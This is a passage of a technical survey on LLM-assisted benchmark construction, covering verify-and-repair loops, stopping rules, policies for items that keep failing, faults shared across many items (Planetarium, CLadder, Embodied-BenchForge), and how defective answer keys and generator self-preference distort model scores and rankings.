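A diagnoser can also decide what goes into a dataset. *Curriculum Brain* (Tamboli, Maddala and Minhaj, 2026) describes a system that lists the concepts and skills in each chapter of an Indian school curriculum. A generator drafts the list from official curriculum documents. One check applies a set of rules, and another fails the draft if it lacks any concept that a model extracted from the chapter's textbook. From the second attempt onwards, the system tells the generator which concepts are missing.

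In the 151 chapters the team examined, the textbook check required 1,591 concepts, and 1,300 of these appear in the final lists. Those lists contain 2,576 concepts, so about half (50.5%) are ones the check required. The check also reported 1,685 extra concepts, which matched nothing in the textbook list. About two thirds of these are missing from the final lists, although extra concepts didn't count as failures and the repair agent was told to remove only clear noise.

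The 50.5% measures how much the check influenced the lists, not how many errors they contain. If a chapter teaches fractions and the generator leaves out common denominators, the check's demand corrects a real omission. If the extraction mistook the title of a classroom activity for a concept, the demand adds an error. Both count towards the 50.5%. Finding the error rate would require comparing the demanded concepts with the curriculum itself, and Tamboli and colleagues have no independent comparison of this kind. Even as a measure of influence, the figure is an upper limit, since the generator might have added some of the concepts on a later attempt anyway.

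Still, the figure shows that the textbook check isn't independent after the first attempt. From then on, a match may only mean that the generator followed the check's instructions. The system never revises the textbook list, so a wrong entry stays mandatory unless someone corrects it by hand, which happened only twice in 241 runs.

The pass rates are therefore weak evidence of quality. The pipeline eventually passed 162 of 168 chapters, but the team resubmitted nearly all of those that failed. Partway through the project, the team changed the checks, the models and the limit on attempts, and the share of runs that ended without a passing draft fell from 84.2% to 8.5%. Part of that drop came from raising the limit from three attempts to six, since 26.1% of the later runs would have failed with a limit of three. But the first drafts' average coverage of the textbook list fell from 40% to 31%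 after the changes.

### When to stop

*Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (Reux, Acher and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a loop stops too early or too late. Models edited the code behind 100 diagrams to follow instructions such as removing the teeth from a drawing of a shark. A checker could ask for changes for up to five rounds, and people rated the results.

The checkers tended to accept too much, so these loops often stopped too early. When a small Qwen model gave its own edits full marks, the human raters agreed that they were perfect only about 30% of the time. For Gemini 3 Flash, the raters agreed around 70% of the time.

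But it isn't safe just to keep revising. The researchers also tested a dummy checker that always reported that the edit hadn't been made. Qwen, which started with 20 to 24 perfect diagrams, improved slightly. Gemini started with about 75 and got worse, because it had more correct diagrams to spoil. Gemini did best, with 85 perfect diagrams, when the checker compared each diagram with versions people had already rated perfect. This checker gave only a score, so the gain came from stopping at the right time. Builders of new benchmarks don't have perfect versions to compare with, but the result shows how much a strong generator could gain from an accurate stopping decision.

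A more practical rule is to stop when repairs no longer help. Curriculum Brain stops after six attempts, or earlier if the number of unresolved problems hasn't fallen for two attempts in a row. After the team's changes, about four fifths of the successful runs passed within three attempts. This rule saves money, but it counts only problems the checks can detect. It also doesn't prevent a repair from undoing earlier progress. Of 271 repairs meant to add missing concepts, 85 lost concepts the draft already covered.

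*Scaffold, Fill, Verify* (Chaves, Novais and Calvache, 2026) describes a system that writes data pipelines for businesses and prevents such losses. Like DRAGO, it compares each change with the last accepted version and keeps the change only if no measure gets worse. If a repair after a failed test run doesn't make the test pass, the system restores the previous version. It also sorts the validator's messages before making any repair, so known false alarms don't trigger changes. The correction loop ends after five cycles, or sooner if the errors stop decreasing.

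This protects only what the tests measure. In the later of two trials, 26 pipelines counted as successes because they ran without an exception, but failed a stricter test that also checked for silent connection failures and empty data.

### What to do with items that keep failing

In the example with 1,000 topics, 146 topics still have no accepted item after three rounds, and 144 of these are hard. Only about 4% of their latest drafts are valid. The table shows how different policies would affect the finished dataset.

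| Policy | Items | Valid | On hard topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard failures after one round | 585 | 85% | 29% |
| Discard failures after three rounds | 854 | 79% | 42% |
| Keep a rejected draft after three rounds | 1,000 | 68% | 50% |
| Have a person replace each failure with a valid item after three rounds | 1,000 | 82% | 50% |
| Continue until every topic passes | 1,000 | 75% | 50% |

Discarding failed items leaves a high share of valid ones without human work, but it changes what the benchmark covers. After three rounds, the example loses 2 easy topics and 144 hard ones. Models may then score higher because difficult material is missing. A builder can limit this by reporting the lost topics or by putting more effort into drafts for them.

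Keeping rejected drafts preserves coverage, but almost all the drafts it adds here are defective. If the builder flags them, users can exclude them and get the same 854 items that discarding them would leave. If users ignore the flags, validity falls to 68%. Continuing until every topic passes gives 75% validity, but none of the 247 defective items are flagged. Keeping and flagging rejected drafts leaves 320 defective items, but only 180 of them are unflagged.

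When a repair fails, the *POLAR-Bench* pipeline (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original sample and records the error. The benchmark tests whether AI agents protect private information, and each of its 7,852 samples includes a document, a privacy policy, a task and an attacker's messages. The pipeline repairs only the parts that fail a check. The team later removed 23 samples whose documents still failed.

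Keeping the original is a good choice when the flag was a false alarm. One POLAR-Bench check looked for the exact words "requires manual review" and rejected a document that said "requiring manual review". The meaning was correct, but the repair instructions require a new document containing the exact phrase. This strictness is partly justified because the benchmark's scoring also relies on matching text. A model judges the attacker's messages instead, so the number of repairs depends on the judge. Three judges accepted 80.0%, 91.7% and 91.7% of the same messages.

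When a repair fails, ActuBench keeps the repaired version with a flag instead of restoring the original. This preserves any improvements the corrector made, along with any damage, while returning to an earlier version removes both. The better choice depends mostly on how good the items were at the start. In the example, an earlier draft is no more likely to be valid than the latest one, because both failed the same check. But in a published benchmark where 95% of items are valid, the same diagnoser will flag 95 sound items and 40 defective ones per 1,000. About 70% of the flagged originals are then sound, so restoring them after a failed repair will usually be right.

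Sending failures to a person preserves both coverage and validity if that person can write valid items on hard topics. FLAME's experts needed 24 minutes to inspect each problem. At that rate, inspecting 146 failures would take about 58 hours, compared with 400 hours for all 1,000 items. Rewriting the failures would take longer than inspecting them. A description of a pipeline may also overstate how much human judgment the pipeline uses. Curriculum Brain is designed to pass failed chapters to a person, but for the chapters that failed after the team's changes, an AI coding agent read the reports and wrote the feedback.

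A person who sees only the failures will also miss the 180 defective items that the diagnoser passed. In the example, the defect rate is highest among items accepted late, at 41% for round three compared with 15% for round one. If the pipeline records the round in which each item passed, a reviewer with limited time can start with the latest ones.

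## How one upstream fault spreads through many items

The loops described so far mostly check and repair items one at a time. But items built together usually share parts, such as a source document, a sentence template, a program that computes the answers, or the code that scores replies. A fault in one of these can affect every item that uses it.

Suppose a builder generates 200 problems like Maya's from the shop's price list, and the program that reads the list drops the footnote about the free pen. All 200 keys are wrong by $2. If a diagnoser catches 80% of the defective items and a corrector fixes 75% of those it receives, the loop will repair 120 keys and leave 80 wrong. The 80% is optimistic, since a diagnoser that reads the same shortened list will probably miss every error. The next batch will have the same fault, because the program still drops the footnote. Restoring the footnote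 and recomputing the keys would fix all 200.

### Sources, scoring code and the number of causes

A shared source can change after a benchmark's release. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests AI agents on command-line tasks. The audit found that 28 tasks, about a third of the benchmark, needed repair. In 43% of them, something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a software package or a web page. One package update can break every task that installs the package. In 57%, the instructions didn't match the tests. For example, one test required a database file to stay identical byte for byte, but this requirement wasn't in the instructions. That fault affects only one task, so repairing that task is enough.

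A fault in scoring code can affect even more items. Language models process text in chunks called tokens, and some scorers identify a multiple-choice option by its first token. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) lists an unfixed fault in its own code that comes from this method. The options "(A)" and "(B)" can begin with the same token, and the scorer then can't distinguish them, however the question's content is edited.

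It therefore helps to count causes as well as defective items. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) presents an automated benchmark auditor that applies a "one-fix test". If fixing one problem would make another finding disappear, the auditor reports the two as a single bug.

### Two template errors in Planetarium

Planetarium tests whether models can translate a description of a planning problem into a formal language. A program writes each description from the reference translation by filling in sentence templates. One group of problems is about robots that paint floor tiles.

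While testing DRAGO, Vaccarino and colleagues noticed that two Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, did unusually badly on these floor-tile problems. In a sample of 100 problems, the text of 58 listed the grid tile by tile, and neither model solved any of them. The other 42 described the grid's overall structure, and Haiku solved 22 of those and Sonnet solved 40.

The template for the tile-by-tile text introduced two errors. It put the robot's name where its position belonged, which produced sentences such as "The robot is at tile robot1." It also reversed every statement about neighbouring tiles, so the text described a mirror image of the reference grid. The models translated the text faithfully but were marked wrong because the reference described a different problem.

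A search of all 6,172 floor-tile items found both errors in exactly half (3,086) and neither in the rest. The benchmark includes each problem in two versions, and the tile-by-tile version was always the faulty one. The 81,027 wrong sentences count as two bugs under the one-fix test.

The errors probably went unnoticed because programs both write the text and score the answers, so nobody has to read the text. All 68,716 sentences about neighbouring tiles also contained the typo "is is", which a reader would have spotted quickly. Planetarium had attributed the low scores to floor-tile problems being less common.

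Repairing only one error hardly helped. With only the robots' positions corrected, Haiku and Sonnet each solved 4 of the 58 faulty problems. With only the neighbouring tiles corrected, Haiku solved 6 and Sonnet 5. With both corrected, Haiku solved 52 and Sonnet 49. A loop that tried one repair at a time, and kept it only if a model could then solve the item, would have rejected most of the correct repairs. Warning Haiku about the reversed order instead of repairing the problems helped it on the faulty ones, but cut its score on the 42 sound ones from 22 to 5.

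The researchers applied both corrections to all 3,086 items and released the result. Their build process searches for the faulty sentences again and stops if any remain. They had to take the robots' positions from the reference translations, because the questions no longer contained them. A corrector given only the question could not have restored the positions, even with a correct diagnosis.

### CLadder's rationales and hidden patterns

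In CLadder, the shared faults mostly leave the answer keys correct. Yu and Luo found that 2,766 of its 8,532 rationales (32%) contain a line of arithmetic that is off by more than 0.05. They don't trace these errors to a single cause, but a rate this high in program-generated text suggests that many share a cause. They note that regenerating the data would repeat the same kinds of defects.

Yu and Luo recomputed 10,112 CLadder labels from the data behind the questions. Only 13 of the original labels contradicted the recomputed ones, although rounding left another 825 unsettled. Seven of the 13 came from formulas that CLadder uses in place of exact ones. One of these formulas estimates a treatment's effect on the people who received it, but weights background factors by how common they are in the whole population. This error affects every question that relies on the formula, though it rarely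 changes the yes-or-no answer.

The faulty rationales don't affect scores that depend only on the yes-or-no answer. In a repair loop, however, a corrector may change a correct answer key to match a faulty rationale.

Other shared faults leave every item correct. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, found patterns in CLadder that reveal the answer without causal reasoning. Many questions about a treatment's average effect begin with two probabilities, one with the treatment and one without. A model can nearly always answer correctly by comparing the two and checking whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease. Some of these questions give as many as seven probabilities, but this shortcut uses only the first two.

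The researchers trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on surface features of the questions, and it predicted 87% of the answers correctly. They also removed the background conditions and the description of the causal links from the questions, which should have made many of them unanswerable, but the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models have most likely learned the patterns from CLadder data in their training sets. The models may also be guessing the usual causal links from the rest of the question, but in either case a high score isn't good evidence of causal reasoning. An earlier analysis by Pacchiardi and colleagues had placed CLadder among the benchmarks least vulnerable to such shortcuts.

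A diagnoser that reads one question at a time can't find a pattern like this, because it exists only across questions. CaDO scans whole datasets for sentences that predict the label, but it checks only sentences without numbers, so it would miss the comparison of two probabilities.

A mistaken diagnosis of a template can also affect many items. *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (2026) reports widespread faults in CLadder and two similar benchmarks. In its CLadder example, which uses invented words, jyka affects yupt, yupt affects kwox, and kwox has a 3% probability with or without jyka. The question is whether jyka makes kwox more likely through yupt, and the keyed answer is no. The paper calls the item unanswerable because it gives no probabilities for yupt. But the item rules out any other causal link, so jyka's whole effect on kwox must pass through yupt. That effect is zero, apart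 from rounding, so the keyed answer is correct. A builder who accepted the diagnosis and changed the template would spoil or remove every sound question of this form.

### How Embodied-BenchForge traces a fault

*Embodied-BenchForge*, published in September 2026, is designed to repair a fault where it first appears. It builds each benchmark in stages, first turning the user's request into a plan, then collecting images or simulator recordings and extracting evidence such as object positions. It then combines the evidence with question templates to produce items and scoring programs.

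Every intermediate product, or artifact, has a declared type, such as "evidence record" or "benchmark item", and a record of the artifacts, template and settings that produced it. These records form a dependency graph, which links each artifact to the ones it came from.

Each artifact type has a contract, a list of requirements that an artifact must meet before the next stage can use it. An evidence record must be traceable to an observation, an annotation or a simulator state. A question's answer must follow uniquely from the recorded evidence. Programs check whatever they can, sometimes by running the task in a simulator. A language model checks meaning, such as whether a task's instruction fits its goal, but it can't override a failed program check.

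In one published case, an item about a robot's path showed the first and last camera images and a map with an arrow for the robot's final direction. According to the answer key, the robot ended up southwest of its starting point, facing west. But the arrow came from position 600 in the recording, while the last image came from position 1,182, when the robot was facing north.

The system traced the error through the dependency record to the evidence, where it had joined the image to the wrong position. Changing only the answer key to "north" would have left the item's arrow pointing west, so the system rebuilt the evidence record, the map and the item, then checked everything that depended on them. It kept the artifacts that didn't depend on the faulty record.

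The rule is to find the earliest faulty artifact and make the smallest repair that can correct it, so the same symptom can lead to different repairs. If one item has a wrong key and its evidence is sound, the system corrects the key. If many items from the same answer program have wrong keys, it reruns or corrects the program. The table lists the six repair operators, with an example of each from the paper.

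| Operator | When the system uses it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Local field repair | One field is wrong, but the evidence is sound | The key named a spatula, but the image showed a ladle. The system changed only the key and its scoring. |
| Template re-binding | Sound evidence is in the wrong place in a template | Only the correct option included an explanation, which gave the answer away. The system rebuilt the options in a uniform style. |
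| Candidate re-synthesis | The evidence and template are sound, but the question or its presentation is not | One final image couldn't show which task a robot had performed. The new item has four images and asks about the order of events. |
| Skill re-execution | A step in the process is incomplete or keeps causing the same fault | A driving question used an internal colour map without the exit labels. The system reran the image-building step to produce labelled road views. |
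| Upstream rollback | The fault is in the plan, a source, the evidence or a simulator state | The arrow on the robot's map came from the wrong position in the recording. |
| Final rejection | No permitted repair can meet the requirements | Two vehicles in an aerial photo were too unclear to compare their distances, so the system dropped the item. |

After each repair, an item must pass the same checks as a new one. This prevents the system from relaxing a requirement to get the item through, but the item may no longer test the same thing. In the re-synthesis example, the original question asked which task the robot had performed, and the new one asks only which of two events came first.

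The system also found shared faults in its interactive household tasks. In one kitchen task, the instruction was to put an apple on the dining table, but the program that checked for success required it on the countertop. The destinations conflicted for all four objects in the task, so an agent that followed the instructions would have failed. A second kitchen task had the same kind of conflict. When the records indicate a common origin, the system repairs the template or the step that produced the tasks instead of editing each one.

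### What the ablations can separate

In an ablation, which tests a system by removing parts of it, the team removed verification and repair together. Across the six question-answering benchmarks, the share of valid items fell from 93.7% to 62.4%. Because the team removed both at once, the test doesn't show how much of the full system's gain came from finding faults and how much from fixing them.

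A second set of tests used only SpatialUAV, a benchmark built from aerial photographs. Each version of the system had to produce 1,000 items. The last column shows the tokens used per valid item.

| Version | Valid items | Tokens used | Tokens per valid item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93.7% | 2.62 million | 2,800 |
| Without provenance-guided repair | 91.8% | 3.93 million | 4,300 |
| Without the test that hides the images | 73.5% | 1.65 million | 2,200 |
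| Without contracts | 62.2% | 2.19 million | 3,500 |
| Inspection only at the end | 10.4% | 1.53 million | 14,700 |

Provenance-guided repair uses the dependency record to decide what to rebuild. Removing it raised token use by 50% but lowered validity by only 1.9 percentage points, a difference that could be chance in a single run of 1,000 items. The record's clearest benefit here was lower token use. This comparison is more informative than removing verification and repair together, because the system could still find and repair faults in both versions.

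The result for inspection at the end shows how much harm a system can do by passing unchecked work from stage to stage, but it doesn't show whether the faults spread from a few shared causes. If an item depended on six independent steps and each was right 70% of the time, only 12% of items would be valid. One broken step that affected nine tenths of the items would give a similar validity rate. Telling these cases apart would require a count of the causes.

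The validity rates are also based on the system's own criteria. An item is "valid" if it meets all of the framework's mandatory requirements. GPT-5.5 Pro checks some of these requirements and also helps write the items. The full system has an advantage on this measure because it repairs items until they meet the requirements or rejects them.

Human ratings provide more independent evidence. Ten people with experience in robotics research or benchmark development scored samples without knowing which version had produced them, and at least three rated each item. Their average quality score was 91.28 for the full system and 68.03 without verification and repair. This makes it unlikely that the whole gain comes from how the system defines validity. However, the raters scored quality on a scale, so their results don't confirm that 93.7% of the items are valid.

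A pattern in the model scores suggests that some shared faults may remain. All 5,035 multiple-choice questions in the driving benchmark, half of its total, test just two skills. All 11 models scored between 0% and 16% on both skills, and GPT-5.5 scored 1% on the larger one. The paper doesn't comment on this. The questions may be very hard, the scorer may give no credit for partly correct answers when several options are right, or the answer program could have a fault. Such a fault probably doesn't affect every question, because people averaged 82% across the benchmark's eight skills. Even with perfect scores on the other six, they would have needed to average about 29% on these two. Checking a few dozen of the questions by hand would be a quick way to find the cause.

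### When the dependency record is incomplete

Other fields already use dependency records to avoid unnecessary work. *Modeling Robotics Dataset Construction as an Artifact-Based Build Process* (2026) treats a dataset like a software build, so when one recording changes, the system rebuilds the data derived from it and reuses the rest. *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs* (2026) contrasts this approach with the usual agent loop, where earlier work exists mainly as text in a conversation, and an agent asked for a small change may rewrite material that the change should not affect.

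Selective repair depends on an accurate record. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026), which applies the same idea to the stored memories of AI agents, describes how a dependency missing from the record leaves some of the damage unrepaired, while a false one makes the system discard sound work. In the price list example, a model might copy a price from an earlier problem instead of looking it up. Unless the record includes that step, correcting the list will leave the copied price wrong.

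When the effects of a change are uncertain, a cautious system can rebuild or recheck more items than the recorded dependencies require. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) points to a database method that first deletes everything a change might affect and then restores whatever still has support. The survey also suggests combining the declared dependencies with a log of what each step read. Checking a sound item unnecessarily mostly wastes computing time, provided that the check doesn't trigger a rewrite, whereas missing a dependency can leave a defective item in the benchmark.

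Builders also need a way to reverse a bad repair. *Scrub Data* (2026), a system for cleaning datasets with coding agents, keeps every version of a dataset along with the script and the request that produced it. Users can return to an earlier version without deleting the later ones, and any new edits start a separate branch. That branch lacks the correct repairs made after the earlier version, so someone has to reapply them.

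### A validator that is independent of the generator

A dependency record helps trace a fault after something has detected it. In *Specification-Driven Benchmarking for Automated Program Repair*, Ebrahim (September 2026) argues that a validator separate from the generator should detect faults. The paper is about benchmarks for systems that fix software bugs. Each item contains a faulty program, a correct version and a set of tests.

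In Ebrahim's design, the builder first writes an executable specification. It sets the programming language, the types of bug, the difficulty, the limits on acceptable repairs and the tests for validity. A scheduler picks a combination that the benchmark still needs, and another component turns it into a prompt for a language model, which writes the item. The validator, which is ordinary code, checks the item against the specification. If the item fails, the system includes the reasons in the next prompt. A final component removes duplicates and keeps the planned mix.

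Ebrahim argues that a component can't objectively validate its own probabilistic output. Fixed criteria outside the model apply the same standard to every item, and other researchers can use them to repeat the decision to accept an item without rerunning the generator.

A small trial used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fill 108 places in three runs. The system filled 102 and ran out of attempts on the other 6. All 102 items had the requested type of bug, according to the validator's own checks. Ebrahim did not test a version in which the generator judged its own items, so the trial shows that the design can work but not how much independent judging contributes. Jin and colleagues found that models are more likely to accept their own wrong answers, which is stronger evidence for separating the roles.

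Even an independent validator can miss an error repeated throughout an item. In Ebrahim's example, the correct program accepts scores from a minimum to a maximum, and the faulty version replaces "and" with "or". The same model response supplies both programs and the tests. If the builder had wanted to exclude the minimum, the model could have mistakenly included it in both the correct program and the tests. The validator would find that the program and tests agree, and would accept the item.

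A mistake in the specification would affect every item built from it. Ebrahim's system labels each item with a code for the exact specification used, so a builder who finds a mistake can retrieve all the affected items. The code doesn't identify items that share an error from a source document or an earlier edit. Finding those would require a fuller record, like the one in Embodied-BenchForge.

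## How defective items distort scores and rankings

A defective item that gets through the loop counts towards every model's score. If such items lower all models' scores by the same amount, the ranking stays the same. More often they lower the strongest models' scores most, and they can raise the scores of models that resemble the generator.

### A ceiling for strong models

Let K be the share of defective items, θ a model's accuracy on the sound items and p its chance of matching the key on a defective one. The formula used earlier for random keys works for any defect:

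measured accuracy = (1 − K)θ + Kp

For a perfect model θ is 1, so its score is 1 − K(1 − p), where p depends on the defect. If the key marks a wrong option as correct and another option is right, a perfect model never matches the key, so its score is 1 − K. If two options are equally defensible, it matches the key about half the time, so its score is about 1 − K/2.

*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) gives a realistic value for K. It matched an earlier re-annotation of the MMLU benchmark to 5,984 questions, of which the annotators had flagged 374 (6.25%). If all the flagged questions had wrong keys, a perfect model would score 93.75%. The annotators flagged 4.7% of the questions in science, technology and maths and 7.0% of the rest, so a perfect model would score 95.3% on the first group and 93.0% on the second. A model equally good at everything would therefore look slightly better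 at science, technology and maths.

When a model answers nearly every sound item correctly, most of its apparent errors come from defects in the benchmark. Suppose one model gets 99% of the sound items right and another gets 97%, so the weaker model makes three times as many mistakes. If 6.25% of the items have wrong answer keys and neither model ever matches those keys, the models score 92.8% and 90.9%. The weaker model then appears to make only about a quarter more mistakes.

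Wrong keys also give weak models some undeserved points, because a model that misses the right option may pick the wrong one marked as correct. If each model spreads its mistakes evenly over the three wrong options, p is (1 − θ)/3, and the formula multiplies the gap between any two models by 1 − 4K/3. With 6.25% wrong keys, a 10-point gap becomes 9.2 points. The order stays the same as long as fewer than three quarters of the keys are wrong, unless the defects favor some models over others.

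### Wrong keys that favour related models

Suppose 4% of a benchmark's answer keys are the generator's own mistakes. A model related to the generator repeats 70% of those mistakes, and an unrelated model repeats 20%. The related model gains 2.8 points from the wrong keys, and the unrelated one gains 0.8. If both get 90% of the sound items right, they score 89.2% and 87.2%, a 2-point gap between equally good models. The unrelated model would have to get about 92% of the sound items right to match the related model's score.

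A larger test doesn't remove this advantage. Schmidt estimates that a score near 90% on a 100-item test is uncertain by roughly 6 points either way, which would hide a 2-point advantage. With 10,000 items the random error would be much smaller, but the related model would still be 2 points ahead.

Kim and colleagues tested an extreme version of this by using one model's answers as the entire answer key. Models less accurate than that one scored higher than they did with the true key, because some of their wrong answers matched errors in the key. The inflation was often greatest for models from the same company as the one that supplied the key. More accurate models scored too low, because they got no credit for correct answers where the key was wrong. A generated benchmark with uncorrected mistakes therefore works worst for models that are better than its generator, which are often the ones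 people most want to measure.

The gap between 70% and 20% is probably larger than belonging to the same model family would produce on its own. Across 349 models on a public leaderboard, Kim and colleagues estimated that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 7 percentage points more often if they came from the same company, and about 8 points more often if they shared an architecture. With a gap of 15 points instead of 50, the advantage in the example would fall from 2 points to 0.6. The generator may gain much more when it takes its own test.

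### Direct evidence of favouritism

Yuan, Li and colleagues, who built BenchMaker, tested for this effect in *Silencer* (2025). They had seven models generate tests with BenchMaker and then take them. To allow for differences in difficulty, they divided each model's score by the average score of a set of reference models, and compared the result with the same ratio on human-written benchmarks. The models' ratios were higher on their own tests, by 0.10 in maths and 0.06 in language understanding. A model with an average score on the human-written maths benchmark would therefore score about 10% above average on its own maths test.

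The researchers then varied one part of the test at a time. Keeping the human-written questions but using the model's own answers as the keys had the largest effect. It accounted for 67% of the combined effects in maths and 80% in language understanding, far more than the model's choice of topics or writing style. Those shares may overstate the role of wrong keys in a finished benchmark, because BenchMaker checks its keys before it accepts an item.

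When the generators compared their answers and revised the keys, the advantage in maths fell only slightly, from 0.12 to 0.11. Two further changes to the items brought it to 0.10, and mixing items from several generators then cut it to 0.02. Mixing dilutes each generator's advantage but leaves the wrong keys in the test. A judge model rated only 89% of the revised keys as correct, so the ceiling on strong models' scores remained.

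A model can also have an advantage on a test that has no answer key. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) asked three models to write texts, mostly in languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three models translated the texts, and the model that had written them scored the translations. Each model ranked itself first on its own benchmark. When an independent metric scored the translations, the advantage shrank but didn't disappear. Part of the advantage came from defective texts. About 22% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's texts were full of repeated phrases, and models translated their own repetitive texts better than their rivals did.

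Results for whole model families are less consistent. In *OenoBench* (2026), a benchmark about wine, Anthropic's models scored 9 to 10 points higher on questions that an Anthropic model had written than on other questions. OpenAI's models showed no difference, and Google's scored 6 to 10 points lower on Google's questions. But every family scored lower on Google's questions, so that deficit is weak evidence about favouritism. Zheng and colleagues make the same point about their computer science questions, where most families had a small advantage on their own items but Claude and Qwen3 had a disadvantage. A fairer measure compares a model's lead over unrelated models on its own family's items with its lead on other families' items.

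An average can also hide a large effect on one model. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), which tests agents on live software tools, found that models scored an average of only 0.5 points higher on tasks written by models from their own family. However, GLM-5.1 passed 71.9% of its own family's tasks and 46.4% of the rest. Judging by its overall score of 50.3%, its family's tasks were only about 15% of the total, but they put it clearly ahead of the third-placed model. Two other models did more than 18 points worse on their own families' tasks, so some of these gaps may be due to chance or differences in difficulty.

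Changing the generator gives a more direct test. *RankJudge* (2026) ranks models by how well they judge conversations. GPT-5.5 generated the published test and came second of 21 models on it. On a smaller test that Claude Opus 4.7 generated, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third, while the other models' ranks hardly moved. *DevBench* (2026), however, compared programming tasks from three generators and found no systematic advantage for models from the generator's family, after controlling for features such as programming language and task type. Rankings on the three sets of items correlated at 0.91 or higher.

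It seems that a generator often has an advantage on items it wrote, and that related models sometimes do too. Apart from the *Silencer* experiments, these studies don't separate the effect of wrong answer keys from that of familiar topics or wording. Benchmark builders can't assume a standard correction. The simplest precaution is to report each model's score without the items its own family generated.

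### Why the hardest items are often the defective ones

Builders often discard easy items so that a test can still separate the best models. This also concentrates defects, because models tend to "fail" items with wrong answer keys, which makes those items look hard. Suppose 10 items in a pool of 200 are defective, and all 10 are among the 50 that look hardest. Defective items make up 5% of the full pool, 10% of the test if the builder keeps the hardest 100, and 20% if the builder keeps the hardest 50.

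When a builder keeps only the items that a model misses, the share of defective items grows as the model improves. Suppose 30 items in a pool of 1,000 have wrong answer keys. A model that gets 70% of the sound items right misses 291 of them, plus nearly all of the 30 defective ones, so about 9% of the retained items are defective. A model that gets 95% right misses only about 49 sound items, so the same defective items make up about 38% of the test.

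*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) studied this kind of filter on image benchmarks and found that keeping the images that models fail raises the share with wrong labels. More accurate filtering models tended to leave more wrong labels than the paper's formula predicted. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified fits this pattern. It examined problems that models often failed and found that more than half had tests that reject correct solutions.

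Without a filter for difficulty, a builder may end up with a clean test that every leading model passes. But items have to be checked for defects after filtering as well as before. In the first example, a sample from the original pool would give a defect rate of 5%, while the rate among the items left after filtering is 10%.

### ActuBench's hardest hundred

Schmidt selected ActuBench's multiple-choice items by having the 50 models under test answer a pool of 200 and keeping the 100 with the lowest average accuracy. About 30 items in the pool still had a failure flag after the loop's single repair. Schmidt describes no step that excluded them, and the selection depended only on accuracy. About 15 flagged items would be in the final 100 if the flags were unrelated to difficulty, but all of them could be if they were also the hardest items.

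The 50 graded models included every model that had built the pool. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the questions and distractors, o3 checked them, and GPT-5.4 mini prepared the notes. Claude Opus 4.6, o3 and two other OpenAI models tied for first place with 98%. Sonnet 4.6 scored lower, but writing the questions could still have given it an advantage too small to put it first. There is no set of items from another generator to test this with.

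For a perfect model to score 98%, K(1 − p) can be at most 2%. That allows no more than 2 wrong keys out of 100 if the top models never match a wrong key, but 6 or 7 if they repeat 70% of the generator's mistakes. A score of 98% also means the test is nearly saturated, even though it contains only the harder half of the pool, so a single disputed key could decide the order of the top models.

At the other end, the models averaged only 7.8% on the hardest item, far below the 25% expected from guessing. This can happen when a distractor is very convincing, but also when the answer key is wrong.

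Defects could affect scores more on ActuBench's open-ended test. It uses 100 different calculation questions, and a judge model compares each free-text answer with the key. The best score was 87%. Schmidt attributes the drop mainly to the lack of answer options, which help a model recognise the right answer. That is reasonable, but wrong keys or ambiguous questions could also contribute. Schmidt's instructions forbid the judge to solve the problem again or argue for another answer, so a model gets no credit for a correct answer when the key is wrong.

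### Building new items around a model's errors

A loop can write new items similar to those that models miss, instead of selecting the missed items themselves. BenchHarness, the system in *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once*, does this in up to two refinement rounds. A Qwen model answers the initial 200-item benchmark, and the Guidance Agent (GPT-6.1 Sol) analyzes the answers and writes advice on what made the missed items difficult. The system uses this advice to build a new set of items from the original source material, which the same Qwen model then answers.

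Without a safeguard, this could multiply defects. If the Qwen model was marked wrong on an item because the key was wrong, the advice might be to write more items with the same fault. The Guidance Agent therefore first checks each missed item and its key against the evidence. It sets aside items whose keys it can't confirm and compares the remaining errors with similar items that the model got right. It then reviews its advice and removes any that doesn't rest on a verified error. If no verified errors remain, it gives no advice.

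This check covers only items the Qwen model misses, so it does not catch a wrong key that matches the model's answer. It is also weaker for audio, because the Guidance Agent receives transcripts while the Qwen model receives the audio. A sentence made unintelligible by background noise would still be clear in the transcript, so the agent could misclassify a defective recording as a difficult one.

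BenchHarness built 16 benchmarks, and human reviewers checked the answer keys of all 3,200 items with help from GPT-6.1 Sol. The table groups the published results by number of refinement rounds.

| Refinement rounds | Benchmarks | Average share of correct items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 100% |
| 1 | 9 | 98.4% |
| 2 | 5 | 96.9% |

The defect rate is higher with more rounds, as expected from the selection argument. But the benchmarks also cover different subjects, and those with two rounds include difficult ones such as geography and animal behaviour. The researchers compared versions of three benchmarks with and without one round of refinement, and judge models gave the answers similar validity scores. The largest difference was on a test of misleading scene descriptions, which scored 97.9 out of 100 with refinement and 99.4 without. One round therefore seems to add few defects at worst.

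The geography benchmark shows that a high score doesn't prove the answer keys are right. The reviewers found 7 defective items among its 200, but GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash each missed only 3, so each must have matched the key on at least 4 defective items. Some of those items may have had two correct options, in which case a model could match the key by answering correctly. Gemini's equal score suggests that GPT-6.1 Sol gained no special advantage here from building the benchmark. Still, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the items, helped to review them and came first or tied for first on six of the seven image benchmarks. It may be the best of the models tested, but these results can't show how much of its lead comes from writing and reviewing the items.

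### What repair did to scores on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) shows how large the distortion can be in a benchmark written by people. According to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 subject experts contributed questions and competed for a $500,000 prize pool. Schmidt notes that HLE, like ActuBench, kept questions that models tended to miss.

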